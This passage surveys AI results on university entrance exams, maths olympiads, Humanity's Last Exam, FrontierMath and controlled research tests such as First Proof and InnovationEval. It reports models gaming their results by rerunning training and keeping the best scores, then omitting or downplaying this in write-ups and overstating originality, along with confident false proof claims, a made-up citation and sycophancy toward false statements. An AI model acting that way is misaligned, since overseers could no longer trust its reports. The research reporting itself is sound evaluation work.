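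The robot's other subjects lowered its total. It scored 525 out of 950, or 55%, on a mock national test, including 95 out of 200 in written English, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). People had translated the physics questions into formal notation by hand. The total would have given the robot a good chance of a place at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities, but applicants to the University of Tokyo need about 80%, according to Business Standard's *Japanese robot flunks top university entry exam*. The team gave up in November 2016. The Japan Times (2016) quoted Noriko Arai, who led the project, as saying that AI was bad at questions that required "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

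Her diagnosis was reasonable at the time, but the obstacle did not last. By 2019, an English program from the same project had scored 185 on the national test's written English paper, as the institute announced in *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. Every year since 2024, LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has given the entrance exams to OpenAI's general-purpose language models.

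| Year | System | National test | Tokyo's own exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Todai Robot | 55% (mock) | 80 / 120 in science mathematics (mock) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 66% | Failed |
| 2025 | o1 | 91% | Passed; 38 / 120 in science mathematics |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97% | Passed with a record total; 120 / 120 in science mathematics |

The national percentages for 2024 to 2026 come from Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* and cover the subjects that applicants to one of Tokyo's humanities programs usually take. LifePrompt blocked web search during these tests. The human average in 2026 was about 58%, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*.

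News reports disagree about whether ChatGPT passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2025. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that o1 first passed the exam that year. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a company official who said that ChatGPT had not come within passing range "last year". The official also said that reaching the top score had taken only two years, so "last year" probably refers to 2024.

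In 2026, LifePrompt gave the models images of the questions from the University of Tokyo entrance exam, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of preparatory schools, marked the written answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in science, compared with 453 for the best applicant to Science III, the medical track. In humanities it scored 452, compared with 434 for the best applicant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 in science, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports.

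Only 110 of the 550 points come from the national test, according to the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績*. GPT-5.2 must therefore have earned at least 393 of the 440 points for the university's own papers, which require written solutions. Successful Science III applicants in 2025 scored between about 369 and 473 points, with an average of 395, according to the same document.

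The comparison is imperfect because the university marked the applicants' papers, while Kawaijuku's teachers marked the models'. The teachers evidently knew they were marking AI answers, since some of them compared the answers with the previous year's AI answers. If they were too generous by 5% of the 440 points, GPT-5.2 would lose 22 points and still be well ahead of the best applicant. The model is also unlikely to have been trained on the exam questions, because OpenAI released it in December 2025, before the exam took place.

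The most surprising change in the series is the jump in mathematics from 38 to 120 points in one year. A trend line through the earlier mathematics marks would have pointed down. Even the old Todai Robot had scored much higher than 38, although on a different exam paper. The teachers attributed the poor 2025 result to mistakes and gaps in the written explanations, but in 2026 they praised the reasoning as extremely sophisticated.

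The Asia Business Daily reports that GPT-5.2 scored only 25% in world history, while Kyodo News reports that score for essay-style questions in subjects like world history. The teachers found that the answers showed knowledge but had weak logical connections, and they deducted points from answers that exceeded the length limit.

Two comparisons weaken the inference, from 100% in mathematics and 25% in history, that the model can calculate but can't write an argument. Gemini scored 80% in history, so the weakness belonged to one model. People also get low history marks at this level. On the 2016 mock paper, students averaged 14.5 points out of 60, or 24%, and Todai Robot got 16. The mock's candidates were weaker than the applicants who eventually get into Tokyo, and another school set and marked the paper, so 25% may still be a poor mark for a successful applicant, though it is much less poor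 than it seems next to 100% in mathematics.

### Korea's entrance exam in November 2026

In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, a more recent Korea Times article, Jung (2026) tested three AI tools on South Korea's new national university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly, by its own estimate in under five minutes. The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 right. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions, and left 12 mathematics answers unconfirmed.

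The questions were too new to be in Claude's training data. But the official answers were already public when Jung checked the results, and he did not standardize which tools the models could use, so the results are weaker evidence than those of a closed exam. They still suggest that language models can now score near the maximum on even a demanding entrance exam.

### What a mark means when a model earns it

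Testing specialists call an exam valid if its scores support the conclusions that people draw from them. Those conclusions usually cover much more than the questions test. A state that licenses someone as a lawyer because they passed the bar exam assumes that they can also interview a client, notice when a document is missing and ask for help with an unfamiliar case. The exam tests little of this, but it works because a person who has learned enough law to pass has usually picked up these other skills at school, at work or just by growing up.

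We can't assume the same of a language model. In the Korean test, Perplexity solved nearly every mathematics question it attempted, but it skipped one because it couldn't reliably read the graph of a function from the file. A student with the same marks would have no trouble reading the graph. Exams are also hard for people partly because they must remember years of lessons and work quickly. These limits matter less for a model, which has been trained on far more text than any student has read and can produce an answer in seconds.

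Satoshi Kurihara, the head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar point about the Tokyo results, telling Kyodo News that high marks for AI are as natural as a calculator's speed at sums and that people remain better at creating new value. The comparison is only partly fair. Somebody has to tell a calculator which operation to perform, while GPT-5.2 had to choose its own methods for mathematics problems it had not seen before and write solutions that satisfied experienced teachers, which takes some combining of known techniques. In Boden's terms, the solutions may have been new to the model but were not new in history, because the examiners had solved every problem before setting it.

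Exam results show that the best models now know most of what universities teach before the research stage, at least where a course can test it with fixed questions, and can apply it to new problems of a familiar type. Whether AI could do this was an open question in 2016 and still a reasonable one to ask in 2020. Researchers need this knowledge too, so a forecaster can no longer argue that AI will fail at creative work because it lacks the education.

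Exams provide much less evidence about what comes after the education. Two of the EPFL study's researchers sorted 207 of its questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify whether a task requires students to remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate or create. GPT-4 did worse on questions at the more demanding levels. But Borges and colleagues found that most of the questions fell into the first four levels, so hardly any tested "create". They had also left out project work, the part of a degree in which students are most likely to choose their own problem.

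## Mathematics contests and expert question sets

Contest problems test ingenuity better than most university exam questions do. They often require only school mathematics, but contestants have to find the approach themselves, whereas most exam questions require a method taught in the course. In 2021 language models failed almost all contest problems. In July 2026 several models solved all six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Researchers have also collected much harder questions from specialists, and the best models now answer most of those too.

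### From MATH to Minerva

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school contests. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. He can choose two yellow marbles, or two of different colors in six ways, so the answer is 7. A program compares the model's final answer with the answer key and ignores the working.

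The best model got 6.9% right. Six university students tried 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, while a three-time IMO gold medalist solved 18 and missed the other two only because of small arithmetic errors.

Making the models bigger barely helped. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the older GPT-2 scored higher because Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it on millions of practice exercises. They calculated that, if scores kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, too many for anyone to build. They also found that models were less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering.

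Fifteen months later, written solutions had become a strength. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Minerva, a general language model further trained on technical text. Minerva solved about 50% of MATH, according to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), which credits much of the gain to chains of thought and to drawing several solutions and selecting an answer. A simple way to select is to take the most common answer, which works because correct attempts give the same answer while wrong ones often differ. A model that solves a problem in only 40% of its attempts will usually get it right this way, provided its mistakes vary.

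Minerva's gains therefore came largely from better training text and more computation per question. A trend line based on model size alone included neither.

### A right answer or a valid proof

By early 2025 the leading models had effectively solved MATH and scored close to the maximum on the AIME, a harder American contest that still requires only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also write the complete proofs required by the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next stage for students who do well on the AIME.

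Problem 5 of the 2025 contest shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. Contestants had to find every positive integer k for which

[C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n. With n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3, which is a whole number only if k is even. That rules out every odd k. Trying k = 2 and k = 4 with a few small values of n suggests that even numbers always work, and they do. Someone can thus reach the correct answer, "all even k", in a few minutes. The hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n, and an answer key can't tell whether anyone has done it.

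Petrov and colleagues ran eleven reasoning models four times on each of the six problems. Two of their four graders marked each solution, and all four had won or competed for a place on a national IMO team. No model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points on Problem 5. Seven of the eleven models scored under 5% overall. The best, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42.

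Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The models almost always claimed success, except in two attempts where OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Faulty logic was the most common error. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern on small numbers and asserted that it held in general. The graders also noted a lack of creativity, because a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

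Petrov and colleagues trace some of these habits to reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for final answers placed in a box, where a program could find them. Many models ended their proofs with a boxed answer that wasn't needed. On Problem 5, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then mistakenly boxed the number 2. Rewarding only the final answer also makes guessing from a pattern a good strategy.

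Olympiad marking gives so little credit for incomplete solutions that a model can be close to solving many problems and still score almost zero. Under the grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a complete and rigorous solution gets 7 points, and one with minor errors or small gaps gets 6. A solution that lacks the proof of a major component can't get 6, and substantial but incomplete progress gets 1. Restating the problem in a promising way usually earns nothing.

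### From under 5% to full marks

Google DeepMind had already reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO, but with specialist systems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and that the computation took two to three days. At the IMO in July 2025, four months after the USAMO, a version of Google's Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems within the 4.5 hours that students get. OpenAI's model matched its score.

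The IMO checked Google's answers but not the system that produced them. Its president said the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to the Himalaya Times (2025). Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same problems according to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests.

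Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were a smaller advance than they seemed. In March, models such as o3-mini failed the USAMO but appeared to have many of the abilities needed to solve it, so small improvements could have been enough. The marking scale supports this reading, and also means that a forecaster should not take a score near zero on a proof contest as a sign that success is far away.

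Later results removed most of the doubt about whether models could write proofs:

| Contest | System | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Best model released before the contest | Just under 5% | Former olympiad contestants |
| IMO, July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 / 42 | IMO coordinators |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale | 86% | Official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Language models, with human review |
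| IMO, July 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 / 42 | IMO organizers |

The model's score on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, would have placed it among the top three human participants. The jury knew that a language model had written the solutions. The Putnam result and the USAMO scores come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes how MathArena grew from a set of contests into a wider testing platform. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, a month after that year's USAMO, so the model could in principle have seen the problems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 95%.

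The social media company RedNote entered its model dots-note-3.0 in the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes the result as the first perfect score by an AI model. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its own system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said the rules banned human intervention during the test.

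Not every system got full marks. Nvidia's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), scored 30 points from the official graders, one more than it needed for gold. It solved four problems completely and got one point for each of the other two.

### What produced the rise

A developer who wants a model to write proofs has to reward valid proofs in training, not only correct final answers. Luong and Lockhart describe new reinforcement learning techniques that used theorem-proving data and multi-step solutions. Google also gave Gemini high-quality solutions, general tips on IMO problems and a mode called parallel thinking, which explores several approaches at once and combines them before answering. Google made these changes together, so its result does not show how much each one contributed.

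A gold medal can take a lot of computation. Nemotron generated about 707 million tokens to find its six submitted proofs, far more text than any contestant could read. The run still finished within 100 minutes because many processors worked at the same time.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) more clearly separates the effect of the model from that of the software around it. It tested five models on the 2026 IMO problems, first in each developer's own coding agent and then in a harness called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which put it above the gold cutoff of 29. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and Claude Fable 5 could not gain any because it solved all six problems in both setups. The harness could not make up for everything the weaker models lacked, and they failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

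Producing many attempts helps only if something can pick out the good ones. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues tried using language models as graders, and the models gave much higher marks than human graders did. Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's o1-pro 21.0 points where the human graders had given 1.2. Another grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, was closer to the human marks overall but favored answers from OpenAI's models. Training a model with such graders would have rewarded it for bad proofs.

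A year later, GPT-5.4's marks for the three USAMO entries in one comparison were within a percentage point of the final human-reviewed marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks could still be much too high. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66%, while reviewers gave 47%. Nemotron's own checks also passed the two IMO proofs that earned only one point each. Models had become useful for judging proofs, but they were still least reliable on some of the hardest problems, where researchers most need help with judging.

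### Humanity's Last Exam

As models saturated short-answer contests, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tried to build an exam with questions at the limits of expert knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the result, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It has 2,500 public questions, about 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in fields from chemistry to classics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription.

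Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for a $500,000 prize pool. They first had to try each question on leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model guessed correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. The organizers kept further questions private to check whether later models had memorized the public ones. They also removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search.

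This selection makes the early scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% in early 2025, but it was one of the models that contributors had used to throw out easy questions. A model will score low on any exam made from questions it failed. Some of the later rise in scores was therefore likely even if models improved only modestly, since a new model would not fail exactly the same questions.

The rise was much too large for that to be the main explanation. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and by June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had passed 40%, as Jedlička reports. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The tools may account for part of the last jump.

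Errors in the answer key also limit how high a score can go. The original reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, so the organizers later recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions. After corrections, they estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. If all of those official answers were wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score only about 85%, and 74.2% would be close to the maximum. But some of the disagreements were probably the experts' mistakes. In several cases, one expert knew of a crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, that others had missed.

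For several 2025 models, accuracy on HLE rose by a roughly constant amount each time the output doubled in length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. Extra reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models may write the most on questions they can't solve.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, goes further into research-level mathematics. Epoch keeps the questions private, which reduces the risk of contamination. Petrov and colleagues point out that this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to follow models' progress or inspect their mistakes. They also object that FrontierMath scores only final answers, so a model may get credit for a correct answer reached through a flawed argument.

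When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised Tier 4 since the launch, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test, but no plausible corrections could explain most of a 92-point rise.

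A benchmark intended to challenge models for years stopped being difficult for them after fourteen months. This is a reason for forecasters not to treat the hardest available test as a limit on what models will be able to do.

### Could the models have seen the questions?

Most of the problems in MATH come from public contests, and their solutions are widely available online, so contamination is as much a concern as it was for the school word problems in GSM8K.

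The best way to rule out memorization is to use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. *MathArena* did this with 162 problems from seven recent contests, and the top models it tested outperformed 99% of the human participants. The AutoFyn researchers used the 2026 IMO, whose problems appeared after the training data of all five models ended, so Claude Fable 5 and the others could not have memorized the solutions.

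A model cannot solve a new problem by recalling it, but it can sometimes use a known technique learned from earlier problems, as human contestants do. This is closest to Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity, and it gives little reason to expect models to invent new techniques.

MathArena also has a benchmark based on research papers, called ArXivMath. A language model turns the main results of newly posted papers into questions with a definite answer, and a person checks them. The models being tested cannot search the web, because the answers are in the papers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of 103 questions from the first four months of 2026. So the skill that models show in contests carries over to some new research results, at least when someone else has chosen the question.

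### Questions with known answers

Contest problems have solutions, but researchers may spend months trying to prove something false. For BrokenArXiv, a test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team altered statements from recent papers to make them false, for example by reversing an implication, and then told models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the error or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%, even though Opus could prove many difficult true statements and had scored 47% on the 2026 USAMO. The MathArena team attributes such failures to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says. Training on problems that nearly always have solutions may also contribute.

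GPT-5.5's much better result suggests that this weakness, too, can shrink quickly. But all the tests in this group are limited to questions whose answers the examiners already knew. BrokenArXiv's examiners knew which statements were false because they had altered them on purpose. The IMO's problem-setters had solutions before the contest, and HLE's contributors had to submit a short, checkable answer and a full explanation with every question, which ruled out unsolved problems.

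## Controlled tests of research ability

Some experiments fall between contests and real research. They use questions from working researchers. The experimenters decide how much help and computing power a model gets, and they judge every answer. Because they count the failures, they can calculate a success rate, and they can also see which part of the work went wrong. These tests take a lot of expert time, so they are small, and newer models are often available by the time the results appear.

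### Ten questions with unpublished answers

A question can have a known answer that is absent from a model's training data if whoever solved it hasn't published the solution. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten such questions in February 2026, from fields including algebraic topology and spectral graph theory. All ten had come up in the authors' research, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The authors posted encrypted solutions and revealed them about a week later.

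Most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps, from larger works whose main results the authors considered too hard for current systems. People had identified these lemmas as crucial before any model saw the questions.

Anyone could take part in this first round, and nobody officially marked the answers, so the reported results are hard to compare. Publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the proofs by the company's internal model are probably correct. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, credit Google's Gemini Deep Think with solving six problems.

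OpenAI's model, which was still in training, solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI withdrew its claim to have solved another problem after experts examined the proof. The company called the process less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

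### The second round, with referees

For the next round, in June 2026, the organizers ran every test themselves. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they also turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models. Nature described this round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

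*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four systems on ten solved but unpublished problems. Outside mathematicians contributed the problems, which had proofs of up to eight pages. Before the test, each contributor wrote down what was new in the human proof and how hard it had been to find. The systems had 24 hours and a single attempt at each problem, with no human help. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if the editors rated it "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions.

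| System | Problems passed, of 10 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | 6 | $3,200 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,800 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,000 |

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. ProofCouncil failed one problem because of an error on OpenAI's servers, and the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved it otherwise. This is probably why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run.

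The organizers first tried the candidate problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This screening may have lowered the scores a little, though similar screening had a stronger effect in Humanity's Last Exam. But the organizers discarded only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer followed too easily from published work.

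### Who supplied the new idea?

The referees' comments are more useful than the totals for forecasting creativity because they show where the ideas in a proof came from.

All four systems solved a topology problem by Sucharit Sarkar, including Momus, which failed the other nine problems. The problem was to determine whether a newly defined kind of space can always be shrunk continuously to a point, and the answer is no. Sarkar had written beforehand that the definition was the novel part. Once his team understood it, they found a counterexample in only a few hours. People had therefore already done the most creative step before the systems attempted the problem.

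Richard Schwartz's problem tested whether a system could find a new proof of something close to a known theorem. He had recently settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years, proving that a strip of paper must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For the test, he restated the theorem for surfaces made of triangles that stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply cite it. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

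Three systems solved it, and all three adapted his published proof for the first half. Two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. The referees wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. But ProofCouncil's example for the second half, built from six triangles, surprised and impressed the referees.

Another problem, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, concerned biased coins whose weights add up to 1. Each coin independently comes up heads with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which the coins that come up heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the individual weights. This doesn't hold for p = 0.6. If there are two coins of weight ½, both must come up heads for the total to reach 0.6, and the chance of that is only 0.6² = 0.36. The hard cases are p ≤ ⅓.

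Milojević and Sudakov's main idea, a combinational one in Boden's terms, was to link the inequality to a 1980s conjecture about sums of numbers. A partial result on that conjecture let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil never found the link, but it proved the inequality for a different family of values, p = 2/k with k at least 6, and the referees considered this part new.

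The most impressive solution was to the problem of whether a system described by an equation with random noise can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The human proof had taken four to five weeks and needed people with different expertise. ProofCouncil found a correct proof using a different approach and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The other three systems failed to solve the problem.

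No system solved Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt relied on a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. The referees saw milder versions of this error throughout the test. Many solutions explained the routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest one only with a phrase like "standard arguments" or an irrelevant citation.

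The systems produced some new arguments, but they did best when the literature already contained something similar. The tests covered only proofs of statements that people had chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving, but they write that they "do not have concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure such discovery.

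### Nine out of ten in October

The third round took place four months later, with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Together, the systems tested solved all ten. The cost fell sharply, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

This time, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could lose points. They gave 0 to a blank answer or one acknowledged as partial. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. The new scoring reflects that a mathematician would usually prefer no proof to a wrong one that takes days to check. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's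 harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. It solved three of the other five.

The other two systems did worse. A harness called MerLean solved four problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models, and Astra alone solved seven. A harness can therefore make a model perform worse as well as better, though some of this gap may be chance. Humanize, built on the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

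*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results into a single success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. The sample is also small. If the ten problems were drawn at random from a large pool, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Still, it is hard to attribute the improvement to luck with the problems, because the best publicly available models went from about two correct answers in February to seven in October while the maximum length of the human proofs more than doubled.

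Writing and citation improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition.

### Can models choose the question?

Chen and Jiang tried to test how well language models pose research problems, a part of mathematics that First Proof leaves out. They built an agent from two OpenAI models. One wrote problems in differential geometry, and the other criticized them until it accepted them. The instructions said that a good problem is deep, connects different fields and is simple to state. Chen and Jiang gave the agent 200 research directions, such as minimal surfaces in spheres, and report that it produced 665 finished problems.

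One of these problems concerns exotic spheres, which have the overall shape of an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. The agent's question was whether an exotic sphere can be the "soul", or compact core, of a certain kind of infinitely extended curved space. As far as Chen and Jiang know, nobody had studied this question.

Chen and Jiang conclude that many of the problems are unknown to experts and valuable for research. But they checked the problems themselves, and they don't report how many passed or compare them with problems written by people. A question can also be unknown because nobody thought it worth asking. They concede that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century, though almost no human-made problem meets that standard either. A fairer test would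 mix the agent's problems with ones from working geometers and have specialists rate them all without knowing who wrote which.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited over 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed ideas from both humans and a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas but slightly less feasible.

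But a proposal can sound original because it skips the details that would expose its problems. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from people and from the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty, and the human ideas ultimately scored higher on many measures.

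If the experts had chosen which ideas to carry out, they might have picked the ones they liked or put more effort into them. Random assignment makes it more likely that a difference that large comes from the ideas themselves. The difference also shows that a high novelty rating for an untested idea is weak evidence of creative capability.

Reviewers may also overrate novelty because they don't recognize the source of an idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi told 13 experts to look specifically for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one. Ordinary reviewers don't look specifically for copying and may not know the earlier paper. In the Möbius problem, the borrowing was easy to spot because the systems had kept Schwartz's terminology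 and one of the referees was apparently Schwartz.

### Agents with a whole project

In the idea experiments, people did all the practical work. In other tests, a research agent has to come up with an approach, run the experiments, interpret them and write up the result.

*Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (Hart, 2025) describes a small test of this kind. Hart asked four leading models to write a short paper on reservoir computing, which uses a partly random network to predict complicated systems. All four handled the derivation well and wrote code that ran the first time. But ChatGPT and Claude used a standard linear method for the predictions, which cannot work well in this setup because the network was linear too. Claude also cited a theoretical guarantee that its choice of method had made invalid. Hart had co-written both of the papers the models were to build on, so he could see subtle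 mistakes, but he was the only judge.

#### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning method as good as one people recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

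On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. Over the same training time, and excluding gains that fell outside the task, it achieved 15%, apparently by using known techniques. Fable 5's method produced almost no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although they had recognized in their reasoning that this would have that effect. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If chance makes individual runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average, even when the change being tested has no effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described their methods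 as more original than they were.

A lack of ideas can't explain the whole failure. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released before the study was finished, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as such, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Since both models probably had the idea already, their results point to trouble with execution. This comparison can't show how much the first two models would have achieved with better execution, because they never found the right idea.

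#### The original authors as judges

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions with no fixed score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the "personas" language models can take on and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model for tables was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days with up to $3,000 of model use, plus extra computing for experiments and full internet access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

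The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with only logistical help from people. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents first went wrong in choosing experiments. They ran weak tests on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped an idea as soon as it failed one. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they were left with the least interesting ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

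They also drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. The agent with the table problem tried six signals from inside the prediction model, found none that helped and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the step "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made much the same objection. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats to their claims without changing the experiments.

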